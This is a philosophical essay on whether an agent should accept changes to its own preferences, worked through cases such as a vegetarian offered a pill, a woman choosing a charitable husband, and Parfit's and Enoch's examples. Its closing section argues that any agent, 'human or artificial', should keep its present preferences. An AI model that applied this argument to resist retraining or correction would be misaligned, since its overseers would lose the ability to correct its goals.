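# Why an Agent Might Refuse to Change Its Own Preferences

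## What it means to choose one's own preferences

People sometimes have a say in what they will want later. Someone who enters a monastery, emigrates or takes a drug that dulls a craving may expect their likes and aims to change, and could have stayed as they were. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, has mostly treated wants as fixed, so it has no ready answer about whether to change them. If someone prefers A to B now, but would prefer B after the change and be happy with B when they got it, why should they resist the change?

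Suppose a vegetarian gave up meat because of how farms treat animals. A doctor offers her a pill that would end her concern for animals and make her enjoy beef. The pill is safe, and she would never regret taking it. If she declines because eating beef is cruel, the doctor can reply that the cruelty will not bother her afterwards. If she objects that she does not want to become someone who is not bothered by cruelty, he can reply that the pill will remove that objection too. The pill would remove every reason she gives for refusing it. But she still has those reasons when she decides, and the doctor has not shown that any of them is mistaken.

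### Preference, utility and expected utility

In decision theory, a preference is a ranking of one outcome above another that guides choice. Most theorists require an agent's preferences to be consistent. If the vegetarian ranks lentils above eggs and eggs above beef, she should rank lentils above beef (transitivity). Many also require her to be able to compare any two options (completeness), which is a demanding standard for a real person.

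When preferences meet conditions of this sort, they can be summarised in a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Most choices also involve chance. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the agent gives that outcome. Standard theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility.

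Suppose a man is deciding whether to eat at a restaurant or cook at home. A good restaurant meal has utility 10 for him, a bad one −5, and a meal at home 4. He thinks there is an 80% chance that the restaurant is good.

EU(restaurant) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7

EU(home) = 4

So he goes out. Doubling all the utilities and adding three to each wouldn't change his choices, because the zero point and the size of the unit are conventions. For the same reason, comparing a 10 on one person's utility function with a 12 on another's requires an assumption about how the two scales relate. So does comparing one person's utilities before and after a change of preference. The doctor therefore cannot justify the pill just by assigning beef a higher utility.

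### A change of belief and a change of preference

Suppose the man hears that the restaurant has lost its cook, and his probability of a good meal falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The expected utility of going out drops to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1, so he stays at home. His preferences are the same as they were yesterday, but he has learned that the restaurant is less likely to satisfy them.

In another version of the story, the cook is still there, but the man has lost his liking for rich food, and a good meal at the restaurant now has utility 3 for him. Going out is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−5) = 1.4, so he stays at home again. An observer who saw only where he ate could not tell the two versions apart. But this time a fundamental preference has changed, one he did not hold merely as a means to something else. He wanted to eat at the restaurant because of the food, but if asked why he liked rich food,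 he would soon have run out of reasons and said that he just did.

News can also cause a fundamental change in preferences. A sociable man who learns of a friend's death may lose all taste for company. The news caused the change, but it gave him no reason to think parties were duller than he had thought. In the sense used here, information explains a change of preference only when the new preference follows from that information and something the person already wanted.

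Some economists deny that anyone needs the second version of the restaurant story. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. On their account people do not ultimately want the goods they buy. They want things that they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill, and "music appreciation" is one of these. Write *M* for the appreciation a person produces, *t* for the hours she spends listening, and *S* for her "music capital", the skill that education and earlier listening have built up:

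*M* = *M*(*t*, *S*)

As *S* grows, each hour of listening yields more appreciation, so she consumes more appreciation. Her utility function stays the same and she just needs less listening for a given amount of appreciation, though her neighbours would say that she has acquired a taste for music. Heroin has the opposite effect. Each dose runs down the capital from which the user produces euphoria, so he needs more heroin to get the same amount. If he cuts back on euphoria only a little in response, he takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

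If this were true of every change, the vegetarian's puzzle would largely go away. An offer to alter someone's tastes would really be an offer to give them a skill or do them damage, and they could judge the results by the same utility function before and after. But Stigler and Becker granted that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and defended it as useful. An economist who may not appeal to a change of taste has to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, and often finds one. That is a good reason to adopt the thesis as a research habit, but a weaker reason to think that a pill could not alter what a person cares about.

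*A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) describes cases that seem hard to explain if tastes are fixed. A capitalist survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. A workaholic reorders his priorities after an illness. A racist gives up his racism after bonding with a new neighbour of another background. These are sketches, not data, and a determined defender of fixed tastes could say that the crash taught the capitalist how short life is. That reply works less well for another of the paper's cases, in which a person's preferences shift because his body is ageing, independently of any wisdom he gains with age.

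Their positive proposal is that an option has many dimensions, of which only some move a given person at a given time. Let *S* now stand for the set of dimensions that move him. Under two conditions, which say roughly that only differences on those dimensions can affect his preferences, the utility of an option *x* is a sum over them:

*u*<sub>S</sub>(*x*) = Σ<sub>j∈S</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>)

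A drinker who attends only to price and sweetness might give one wine 3 and 2 and another 1 and 2, so he prefers the first by 5 to 3. Then oak begins to matter to him. The first wine has none and earns 0, the second earns 5, and he now prefers the second by 8 to 5. He may have known about the oak all along. A dimension can also stop mattering, which is hard to explain as learning. A poor man who grows rich may stop caring how his options bear on poverty without forgetting anything he knew about it. Dietrich and List's model keeps stability at a lower level, since the value the drinker puts on each dimension is the same before and after his preference between the wines changes.

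*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares three models by how much they can explain. In the most restrictive, every change of preference comes from new information. The second also allows changes in the agent's prior beliefs, and the most general allows fundamental desires to change too. The general model can describe whatever the narrower ones can, so the case for fixed tastes has to rest on simplicity, and that advantage shrinks each time a defender posits another unobserved commodity to keep tastes constant. It seems reasonable to accept that fundamental preferences sometimes change, but to check first whether beliefs or costs would explain the case at hand.

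### Preferences about preferences

People also care which preferences they have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard example, a drug addict who hates his addiction. The man wants the drug and also wants to stay off it, and he always gives in to the craving. But he wants the desire to stay off the drug to be the one he acts on. This is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have.

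The unwilling addict wants to abstain, and he also wants that desire to prevail over his craving. Frankfurt compares him with another addict, whom he calls a wanton, who may have the same craving and the same desire to abstain but does not care which prevails. Even if the two men's first-order desires are equally strong, only the unwilling addict is defeated when the craving wins. His wanting the desire to abstain to prevail is therefore different from having a stronger desire to abstain.

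A person can have a second-order preference without the matching first-order one. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better. He does not want to take the drug, and he may sensibly make sure, before the craving comes, that he will be unable to take it.

None of this fits easily into a theory with one utility function per person. Stigler and Becker conclude that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences would be worse off if someone prevented him from using it. That is correct by the single function they give him, but it leaves him no second point of view from which to hate the habit. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey proposed letting an agent rank its own possible rankings, which could add one, but philosophers dispute whether this works. On some plausible assumptions, a minimally rational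 agent must rank its actual preferences first, and then nobody could be an unwilling addict.

The vegetarian can refuse the pill without any second-order preference, simply because she opposes farming animals and foresees that after taking it she would pay for it. She may also dislike the idea of being callous, whatever she ends up eating. The doctor could test which reason she is acting on by promising that she will never be able to get beef. If she then accepts the pill, she was worried about the animals, but if she still refuses, she probably minds what she would become. Second-order preferences can also favour change. The unwilling addict, for example, would presumably welcome a pill that ended his craving.

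### The present ranking and the later ranking

The doctor and the vegetarian rank the same outcomes by different standards. The vegetarian uses the present ranking, based on her preferences when deciding whether to take the pill, while the doctor uses the later ranking, based on the preferences the vegetarian would have after taking it. She now prefers a life without beef to one in which she eats it cheerfully, but after the pill she would prefer the reverse.

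The present ranking need not favour the present state of affairs. A man who dislikes olives may already think it would be better to like them and eat them than to go on picking them off his pizza. His present ranking covers outcomes in which his tastes are different, and it happens to put one of those first. Nothing stops the vegetarian from counting her own future enjoyment as a point in favour of the pill either. It just has to compete with what she thinks about animals. (Some preferences, moreover, matter to a person only for as long as she has them, and perhaps her dislike of the taste of beef is one.)

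"I shall be happy with B" also combines two claims, that the person will rank B above A and that she will enjoy B. One can be true without the other. A father can prefer that his daughter thrive after his death, though he will not be there to enjoy it, and a convert can come to prefer fasting without ever finding it pleasant. Economists once tied utility to pleasure, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure on a numerical scale and that social scientists should make only comparisons of more and less. Preference then replaced pleasure as the basic notion.

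The original question is somewhat less puzzling once the two claims are separated. Even if a person will later rank B first, she still needs a reason to be guided by that ranking now. The fact that she will enjoy B is usually some reason to choose it, because most people care about their own happiness, but they seldom care only about that. Her later ranking has a stronger claim when she is the main person who will live with the result, as with a choice of dinner or wallpaper. That claim is weaker in the vegetarian's case, because her choice also affects animals. Theorists have proposed several rules for weighing the two rankings, and they disagree about cases like hers.

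A person can refuse a change in her preferences only if she foresees it and is able to decline it. The businessman in the plane did not foresee the crash and could not have declined its effect on him, so it makes little sense to ask whether he should have. A student who expects a career in finance to make her care more about money can still refuse that change if she has not yet signed the contract.

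## The case of the charitable spouse

A woman wants to marry a charitable man, but she dislikes the traits such men tend to have. They bring up famines at dinner, refuse to gossip, and cancel a weekend away because a stranger needs help moving house. Two men want to marry her. B is good company and gives nothing to charity, while C gives away a fifth of his salary and most of his Saturdays. She would marry B if her tastes stayed as they are. But she could come to like these traits by spending a year among C's friends or taking another of the doctor's pills, and then she would marry C and be happy with him.

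To advise her, we would need to know why she wants a charitable husband and why she dislikes the traits. Her dislike is the only thing keeping her from what she wants, but that doesn't settle whether she should change. As in the vegetarian's case, future contentment is a poor reason to start liking something she now objects to.

Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, describes a similar predicament. A man has met the perfect woman and could love her if her addiction to tartan did not annoy him so much. Macintosh thinks it can be rational to acquire a liking in order to get something else. People usually come to want a thing because it leads to something they already want, as good grades lead to graduate school, or because it is of a kind they already like, as when a Fellini fan hears of another of his films. Tartan appeals to this man in neither way. He would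 benefit only from liking it, because he could then love the woman.

### Why someone might dislike charitable people

The dislike need not be mean-spirited. Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, wrote that she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were moral saints, meaning people whose every action is as morally good as possible. A man who spends all his time feeding the hungry cannot also read Victorian novels or play the oboe. Because he tries to see the best in everyone, he cannot in good conscience enjoy sarcastic jokes about them, and Wolf worried that he would turn out dull-witted, humourless or bland. If he cheerfully gives up his fishing trip whenever morality requires it, one may wonder whether he ever loved fishing. C is generous and busy but not a saint, so he presumably has these faults in a milder form.

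In Wolf's view, the fact that saints lack qualities we happen to like isn't by itself a reason to reject sainthood as an ideal, but it is a reason if we *ought* to like those qualities. So a woman who calls C dull may simply be bored, or she may be judging that a life without irony or idle pleasure is poorer. She could stop being bored without giving up anything she cares about, but if she stopped making that judgement, she would, as she sees it now, have stopped noticing something true. Wolf also allowed that saints may make people uncomfortable by exposing their faults. If that is why C bothers the woman, she might be glad to get over her discomfort.

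She may also be wrong about what C is like. In *Saints*, a reply to Wolf, Adams (1984) pointed out that the people we first think of as saints fascinated almost everyone who dealt with them. People may have forgotten the dull saints, so this is weak evidence about charitable men in general, but it is a good reason to have dinner with C before taking a pill. If she enjoys the evening, she has learned something about C and doesn't need to change her tastes. Suppose she has had the dinner and did not enjoy it.

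### Three women with the same wish

Ruth's dislike of charity is a value. She thinks that a married man's time and money belong to his household, and that it is wrong to give them to strangers. She also admires warm-hearted men, so she would like a charitable husband in that respect, but she cares about this much less. She now rates marriage to B at 10 and marriage to C at 2, even after counting the pleasure she would take in C if she changed. After the change, she would rate them the other way round.

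Present ranking: B = 10, C = 2

Later ranking: B = 2, C = 12

Ruth declines the pill because, by her present ranking, it would replace a marriage worth 10 with one worth 2. The doctor might object that she would end up with 12 instead of 10, but those two numbers are on different scales, as in the vegetarian's case. Even if someone could match the scales, Ruth might ask why she should aim to be content with a husband who, as she sees it, takes from his own children.

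Helen wants a charitable husband for the good he would do, which is worth 8 to her, but she finds charitable men's company tiresome. Enjoying her husband's company adds 5 to the value of a marriage for her, and disliking it subtracts 5.

B, present tastes: 0 + 5 = 5

C, present tastes: 8 − 5 = 3

C, changed tastes: 8 + 5 = 13

Helen marries B if she stays as she is and C if she changes, and the marriage to C after the change is worth 13. All three numbers come from her present ranking, so there is no need to compare the earlier Helen with the later one. She accepts the change because it gets her something she wants now. She could marry C without changing, but she would only be tolerating him for the sake of his good works, and she would rather marry B.

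Helen would enjoy her husband's company in either marriage, so her gain of 8 is simply the worth of the good that C does. More generally, let *g* be the worth of that good, *e* the value of company she enjoys, and *d* the loss from company she dislikes. The change is then worth

(*g* + *e*) − max(*e*, *g* − *d*) = min(*g*, *e* + *d*)

With Helen's numbers, changing her tastes is worth 8, the smaller of 8 and 10. If she valued the good at 20, she would marry C with or without the change, and the change would be worth 10 because she would enjoy his company instead of enduring it.

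Nora cares only about enjoying her husband's company. She would like a charitable husband because her sister has one and the couple seems happy. As she is, she would enjoy B's company, which is worth 5 to her. After the change, she would enjoy C's company, which is also worth 5. She doesn't care about the good C does, so *g* is 0 and she is indifferent to the change.

A small practical advantage would be enough to decide it. *What preferences do you want?*, from the American Institute for Economic Research, describes an imaginary shop that sells preferences. One of the cheapest is a preference for potato chips over fresh bread and for fresh bread over caviar, because a person who has it can be very happy eating junk food. The moral is that people should want to prefer cheap things. This is sound advice for Nora, who should learn to like men like C if they are easier to find than men like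 B. Ruth should not follow it, because she would think a charitable household wrong even if it were easier to find.

### Getting what one wants and enjoying what one gets

Macintosh distinguishes three theories of rational choice that bear on these marriages. On the theory he defends, a rational person tries to bring about what she prefers when she chooses, whether or not she will still want it when it comes. On a rival theory, she tries to bring about what she will want when she gets it, and she counts her future preferences equally with her present ones. On a more conservative rival, she counts only what she wants now and will still want when it arrives.

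Nora is indifferent under all three theories. Helen should change under all three, since she will still want the good that C does. But the theories give different answers for Ruth. If 12 on her later scale is more than 10 on her present one, she should change under the theory that counts future preferences. Under the other two, she should refuse.

The theories also give different results if we change Helen's pill so that it would make her enjoy C's company but stop caring about his good works. C would do them anyway, so on Macintosh's theory the marriage is still worth 13. Both rival theories would leave out the 8 for his good works, because Helen would no longer want the good when it came about. That leaves 5, the same as for B.

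Macintosh answers the rivals with the example of life insurance, which people buy to provide for their families. The buyers will be dead when the money arrives, so a theory that counts only what people still want when they get it cannot explain why paying for the insurance is rational. This is a strong reason to think that some outcomes matter to a person even if she will have stopped wanting them, but it doesn't show that all of them do. Helen's wish to avoid earnest talk at dinner, for example, seems to matter only while such talk bores her.

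Wanting an outcome therefore does not settle whether to acquire the liking that would lead to it. Knowing how a woman would rate the two men before and after the change does not settle it either. Suppose another woman has the same four numbers as Ruth, but rates C at 2 now only because his company bores her. She already thinks marrying him would be worth 12 if he stopped boring her, so she should take the pill. Ruth should refuse it, because she thinks marrying C would be worth 2 even if she came to enjoy it.

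In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn argues that even a much fuller description can be inadequate. The models he criticises use a decision tree that gives the person's options, probabilities and utilities at every point where she might have to choose, and they allow her utilities to change along the way. Spohn holds that two situations can share the same tree and still call for different decisions. Sometimes a person should predict what her later self will choose and plan around it, and sometimes she should fix the later choices in advance. He thinks the tree leaves out what she would need to know to tell which. Ruth can avoid this problem by declining the pill. She would face it if she expected her values to drift towards C's whatever she did, and had to decide whether to marry B quickly.

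### Costs and failed attempts

So far we have assumed that changing a preference has no drawbacks and is certain to work. MacIntosh's earlier paper, *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992), considers cases where these assumptions fail. He thinks that a perfectly rational person's preferences would change as soon as she saw the advantage, much as her beliefs change when she sees new evidence. Real people may need conditioning or some other treatment. They should then compare the expected utility of changing by that method, including its drawbacks, with the expected utility of staying as they are. Some people will be unable to change at all. MacIntosh thinks this excuses them and is no objection to his theory, but he adds that they should plan around their limits. Helen, for example, should not marry C counting on a liking she will never acquire.

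Suppose that Helen would have to give up 3 units of utility to spend a year among C's friends, and that the year has a 40% chance of changing her tastes. If it fails, she can still marry B.

EU(try, then choose) = 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 5 − 3 = 5.2

This is slightly better than the 5 she can have with B now. But suppose C will not wait, so she has to marry him first and hope to grow fond of his ways. (Marriage might also change whether she wants to be married, which is a separate problem.) If the attempt fails, she is married to C with her old tastes.

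EU(marry C, then try) = 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 3 − 3 = 4

Now she should marry B. With these numbers, an attempt before the wedding is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 37.5%, but an attempt after the wedding is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%.

The year could also make her dislike B's company without making her like C's. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this, a 40% chance of success and a 40% chance of no effect. If she disliked both men's company, marrying B would be worth −5 to her and marrying C would be worth 3, so she would marry C and put up with him.

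EU(try, then choose) = 0.4 × 13 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 − 3 = 4.8

Helen should then leave her tastes alone. MacIntosh advises people to change their preferences no more than necessary, and this example gives one reason why. If Helen can learn to like C's earnestness and still like B's jokes, she can be happy with B if C marries someone else.

MacIntosh allows that a person may care most about staying true to her present self, and that changing her preferences would then not be rational. Suppose Helen objects to being altered at all, and her objection has a weight of 9, but the change again has no other drawback. Marrying C with changed tastes is now worth 13 − 9 = 4, so she marries B.

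For Nora, any cost at all is enough to make her stay as she is and marry B. Ruth's case is odder, because a less reliable pill is better for her. If the pill is free and works with probability *p*, then

EU(pill) = 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 8*p*

A pill that always works is worth 2 to Ruth, one that works a quarter of the time is worth 8, and a sugar pill is worth 10. If the doctor said he had made the pill more reliable, Helen would be pleased, while Ruth would be more determined to avoid it. How a person reacts to such news is therefore some evidence of whether her dislike is a taste or a value.

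If someone offered Ruth a benefit worth more than 8 by her present ranking, such as enough money to look after her parents in their old age, she should take even a pill that always works. She would then be marrying C for her parents' sake, though after the pill she would also be glad to have him.

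## Tastes, values and preferences that depend on being held

A child who hates spinach says he is glad he does, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. One American usage guide credits a version of this joke to the lawyer Clarence Darrow, but O'Toole (2017), in *Irish bull*, found it in a private journal that the novelist George Sand kept in about 1835.

The child's reasoning looks a lot like the vegetarian's. The vegetarian declines the doctor's pill because it would lead her to eat beef, which she thinks is cruel. Both imagine having a different attitude and judge the result by the attitude they have now. Yet only the child's reasoning is funny, so he must be making some mistake beyond judging by his current attitude.

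He is wrong about what he dislikes. Eating spinach is bad for him because he finds the taste horrible, and he wouldn't find it horrible if he liked it. Suppose these are his utilities, all from his present ranking:

Eating spinach and hating it: −5

Eating no spinach: 0

Eating spinach and enjoying it: 3

If he liked spinach he would get the 3, but he imagines getting the −5. Once he corrects this mistake, his present ranking favours liking spinach. The vegetarian has not made this mistake, because she objects to what happens to the cattle, which would be the same however much she enjoyed the beef.

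In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, the philosopher David Enoch borrows the joke from Christine Korsgaard and turns it into a test by trying it on other subjects. A woman from the twentieth-century West is happy that she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed that the earth is at the centre of the universe, which is false. A man who grew up in the United States in the late twentieth century is happy that he didn't grow up in the eighteenth, because he would have accepted slavery and racism, which are wrong. Enoch finds neither remark funny. The earth's orbit doesn't depend on what the woman believes, so it makes sense for her to hold it fixed while she imagines being mistaken about it. The man seems to treat the wrongness of slavery in the same way. Enoch concludes that a subject is probably all about us and our likings if the joke works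 for it, and more objective if the joke falls flat.

The joke can also stop being funny if the speaker has a practical reason to avoid the thing. Someone might be glad not to like cigarettes because otherwise he would smoke, and smoking causes cancer. This makes sense even if he has no moral view about smoking and cares only about his own health. The child would also have made sense if he were allergic to spinach. So before applying the test, we need to know why the speaker objects to the thing.

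### Preferences that lapse

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes the feature of desires that the child overlooks. A man who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if he still wants to swim by then. If he no longer wants to, he loses nothing by staying on the beach. Parfit calls such a desire conditional on its own persistence, meaning that its satisfaction matters to the man only while he still has it.

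Parfit also explains why so many desires are like this. We often want something because we expect that getting it would please us or that missing it would upset us. Neither is true once the desire has gone, so it is natural not to care in advance whether we would get the thing then. But we don't want everything for this reason. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions and her fears of failure. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will soon fade, but he wants her to succeed even if she does so after he has forgotten her.

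Many preferences are a mixture. Suppose that getting something is worth *a* + *b* to a person now if she will still want it when it comes, and only *a* if she won't. For the swimmer, *a* is 0. For the traveller who wishes the stranger well, *b* is 0. A woman who gives money to restore a chapel might put *a* at 6, because she wants the frescoes to survive, and *b* at 2, because she looks forward to sitting under them. If *p* is the probability that she will still care when the work is finished, then

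EU(restoration) = 6 + 2*p*

If she would have to give up 7 units of utility for the restoration, she should do so only if she thinks she is more likely than not to go on caring. If she would have to give up 5, she should do so even if she is sure to lose interest.

Tastes are usually conditional on persistence, because the point of satisfying a taste is an experience that requires having it. Values usually aren't conditional in this way, but some preferences other than tastes are. A student may want to become a barrister because she thinks the work is important, and put up with years of tedium to get there. If she lost her interest in the law before she qualified, she might see no reason to continue.

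A preference can also be satisfied without giving anyone pleasure, which Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, calls objective satisfaction. A painter who wants his picture to hang in the Metropolitan Museum gets this when it hangs there, even if he never hears about it. A taste for chocolate can hardly be satisfied this way. But a preference that doesn't depend on the agent's knowing it is satisfied may still depend on the agent's continuing to hold it. The painter may want his picture to hang there whether or not he finds out, yet not care what would happen to it if he came to despise his early work.

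### Food, music, friends, causes and the dead

Preferences about food are mostly conditional, but a chef may dread coming to like processed cheese, even though he knows he would enjoy it. If he values his palate because he cooks for other people, his fear is as sensible as the smoker's. But he may just think that liking processed cheese is beneath him. In that case he has a second-order preference, which is mainly about what he likes rather than about the cheese.

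Music is harder, and Enoch leaves it to his readers as an exercise. He asks them to think of music that they both like and think is good, and whether it would still have been good if they hadn't liked it. Someone might be glad she had piano lessons as a child, because otherwise she would never have cared for Bach, and Bach is wonderful. People will probably disagree about whether this is funny. If she means only that Bach gives her pleasure, then without the lessons she might have got as much pleasure from something else. If she means that she would have failed to hear something in the fugues, her remark resembles the one about astronomy. Most music lovers seem to mean both, and they may not know in what proportion.

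A woman's feelings about an old friend are also mixed. She wants him to recover from an operation, and would want this even if she expected them to drift apart. She looks forward to their Friday dinners, but mainly because she enjoys his company. It is less clear what she wants for the friendship itself. She would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to him, but she may not want her indifferent future self to keep turning up on Fridays and pretending. If so, her preference for his company is conditional on persistence, and she also wants it to persist. So a person can sensibly refuse to lose a preference even if its object would not matter to her once the preference had gone.

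To illustrate devotion to a cause, Parfit imagines spending fifty years working to save Venice and making regular payments to a Venice Preservation Fund. His two strongest desires are that Venice should survive and that he should be one of its saviours. He wants both even if he later stops wanting them, so neither desire is conditional on his continuing to have it. Then he develops a new passion and no longer cares what happens to the city. The question is whether he still has a reason to pay.

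Parfit uses the case to argue against the view that a person has most reason to do whatever best fulfils his desires over his whole life. If those desires count equally no matter when he has them, and strong ones count for more the longer they last, fifty years of caring about Venice may outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he will never again want to pay. H. E. Baber accepts that fulfilling past unconditional desires can add to a person's well-being. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a University of Oxford talk, argues that theorists who explain well-being by the fulfilment of desires have to reject that claim.

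While Parfit's campaigner still cares about Venice, that concern gives him a reason to avoid whatever would distract him, or to give the fund a large sum before his interest fades. Someone who doubts that he has any reason to keep paying once it has faded can still think he was right to resist the change.

Finally, suppose a dying woman asks her son to look after her garden, and he promises to. If she expects no afterlife, her wish is unconditional in Parfit's sense, like the wishes of people who buy life insurance for their families. The son may come to hate weeding. If he had taken up the garden only for pleasure, he could then stop, but he made a promise, and people ask for promises partly to guard against such changes of mood.

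He has to guess what his mother wanted, because he can't ask her. Perhaps she wanted him to keep the garden only if it made him happy, or only if she would still have wanted it after seeing how much he gave up for it. Neither condition requires that she still want it now. It is also unclear whether letting the garden go would harm her. Parfit discusses the view that a man's life goes worse if his life's work comes to nothing after his death, and thinks that both the view and its denial seem defensible.

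### A type of mate, or a mate one finds attractive

People are sometimes unsure what their own preference is about. In an online discussion of whether changing a person's sexual orientation would erase one of his values, a man attracted to men asked how anyone could tell whether he valued finding a mate of a certain type or finding a mate he found attractive. At present, the same men meet both descriptions. If someone changed what he found attractive, he could still find an attractive mate, but one of a different type.

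The person he was arguing with took his unwillingness to have his criteria altered as good evidence that he valued the type, presumably because someone who only wanted to be attracted to his mate wouldn't mind which criteria he had. Like Nora, who wanted a husband whose company she would enjoy, such a person should welcome the change if the new type were easier to find.

Another participant replied by imagining that someone points a strange device at him and announces that it will make him stop wanting and liking chocolate and start wanting and liking aubergines. He would object only because he doesn't want anyone rewiring his brain. He doesn't think liking chocolate is any better than liking aubergines.

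This reply weakens the evidence without removing it. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a man values the type and that he values only being attracted. If he values the type, there is a 95% chance that he will refuse the change. If he doesn't, there is still an 80% chance that he will refuse, because he dislikes the device. After he refuses, the probability that he values the type is

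(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

His refusal is very weak evidence that he values the type. If the method were gentle enough that only 20% of those who don't value the type would refuse it, the same refusal would raise the probability that he values it to about 0.83.

The question also leaves out a third possibility, that a married person may refuse the change because of the particular person he married, without having strong views about types of partner. The man remarked that losing his attraction to men would be decidedly inconvenient for his marriage.

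The participants distinguished wanting, liking and approving. Roughly, to want chocolate is to feel drawn to it, and to like it is to enjoy eating it. To approve of wanting or liking it is to think that doing so fits the kind of person one wants to be. A person can have one of these attitudes without the others. An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug but disapproves of wanting it. The device would alter wanting and liking. The man attracted to men said that the change he had in mind would do the same, and that it would no more make him someone else than losing his taste for beef would. He approved equally of people who seek mates of the same sex, of the opposite sex, or none at all. His opponent had been imagining a change that also altered the man's approval, and agreed that he would be the same person if his approval stayed the same.

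So they had partly been talking about different pills, and, as the man who liked chocolate noticed, they had also been using "approve" in different ways. Someone can approve of a quality in people generally, or he can be attached to having it himself. A man may think every orientation is equally good and still be attached to his own, as he may be attached to his native language without thinking it better than others. When he decides whether to accept the change, his attachment counts against it even though his general opinion is neutral.

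Asking people to justify such an attachment may not help much. One participant suggested that he would probably have found a justification for whatever orientation he had, so he doubted that his actual justification was worth much. He also suspected that people asked about a hypothetical pill might answer in ways meant to please potential partners.

We would learn more by varying the offer. If the chocolate lover wouldn't mind his liking fading with age, he objects to the device. If he would accept a liking for aubergines on top of his liking for chocolate, he objects to losing something. The participant who had argued that orientation is a value was far from sure about refusing a pill that would produce attraction to both sexes, which suggests that the loss mattered there too. If a man would refuse the change however it came about, even if he would gain as much as he lost, it is more plausible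 that he values the type.

### Whether the joke shows that anything is objective

Enoch calls a subject objective if the truths in it exist independently of what we think or feel about them. He has two more tests besides the joke. The first is whether a claim would still have been true if our beliefs and practices had been different. Top hats would be in fashion if we all wore them and thought they were cool, but smoking would cause cancer even if we all thought it harmless. He thinks that discrimination against women would also be wrong even if everyone approved of it. The second test is what a disagreement feels like to the people having it. To Enoch, an argument about abortion feels like an argument about the causes of global warming, and nothing like one about whether bitter chocolate is better than milk chocolate.

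Enoch thinks these tests show that moral claims are meant to be objective, but he doesn't claim they prove that there are moral facts. In the same way, a devout Catholic may say, without joking, that he is glad he was raised Catholic because otherwise he would have missed the truth. This shows what the world would have to be like for his beliefs to be true, but not that they are true.

The joke may not show even this much. Suppose that Parfit's traveller could help the stranger from the train by posting a letter next week, and that someone offers to cure him of his sympathy before then. He declines, because if he stopped caring he wouldn't post the letter, and he wants her to succeed. Nobody would laugh at that. But he needn't think that she objectively ought to succeed, or that the other passengers are wrong not to care. His reason makes sense simply because his desire for her success doesn't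 depend on his continuing to have it.

A subjectivist about morality, who holds that moral judgements depend on the attitudes of the people who make them, can likewise oppose slavery in every situation he considers, including one in which he approves of it. When he imagines his eighteenth-century self buying slaves, he judges the purchase by his present attitudes and is horrified. He says slavery would still have been wrong had he approved of it, because he uses "wrong" to express his present opposition. The joke is a problem for a cruder subjectivism, on which an act is wrong for a person only while that person disapproves of it. If people thought about slavery that way, the man who was glad to have grown up in the twentieth century would sound as silly as the child.

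An objectivist will reply that the slave-owner has missed something. The subjectivist can partly agree, since he rejects the slave-owner's attitude and would want him to lose it, but he doesn't think there was a fact for the slave-owner to discover. The joke can't settle this disagreement, because neither of them finds the remark funny. Enoch reports that many philosophers who reject his view try to show that their own theories pass his tests, and that others dispute whether they succeed. The joke seems to be a good test of whether a preference is conditional, but objectivity is only one explanation of why some preferences aren't.

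Enoch also draws the line in a more practical way. In the 3:16am interview *Shameless Realism Goes Robust*, he says that a conflict over ice cream flavours calls for a symmetrical solution, while in some other conflicts we may be justified in standing our ground. A similar distinction applies to conflicts between a person and his later self. Parfit borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. He could treat both sets of values as mere preferences and make sure a respectable middle age remains possible. Or he could be so convinced that his future values are worthless that he gives them no weight now.

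A person who expects to become conservative has to compromise now if he should give equal weight to his present and future desires. He shouldn't sign a petition, for example, if it might embarrass his later self too much. Parfit thinks this is indefensible for values. No one can honestly say "this is true, but I do not now believe it", although anyone can say that he may stop believing it one day. A rational person must therefore give priority to the values he now accepts, even if he expects to reject them later.

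This argument works best for the petition. Some of the other items on the young man's list look more like tastes. If he likes risks because they thrill him, and expects them only to frighten him at forty-five, he has no reason to plan a dangerous middle age and should probably start a pension. A subjectivist can accept this advice too, provided the young man's political commitments are unconditional.

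The objectivist also has to consider that his later self may be right. If the young man expects to change his mind because he will hear better arguments, that prediction is some evidence against his current view. The doctor's pill gives the vegetarian no such evidence, because it would work equally well whether or not she was right about the cattle.

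## The argument for keeping one's present preferences

The vegetarian and Ruth refuse their pills for the same reason. Each foresees that the pill would lead her to do something she now objects to, such as eating beef or marrying C. We can set out their reasoning as an argument that applies to any agent, human or artificial.

1. An agent chooses between acts by comparing the outcomes it expects from them.
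2. It ranks those outcomes by the preferences it has when it chooses.
3. If it changes its preferences, its later self will act on the changed ones.
4. So, other things being equal, the change will lead to outcomes that the agent now ranks lower, and it should keep the preferences it has.

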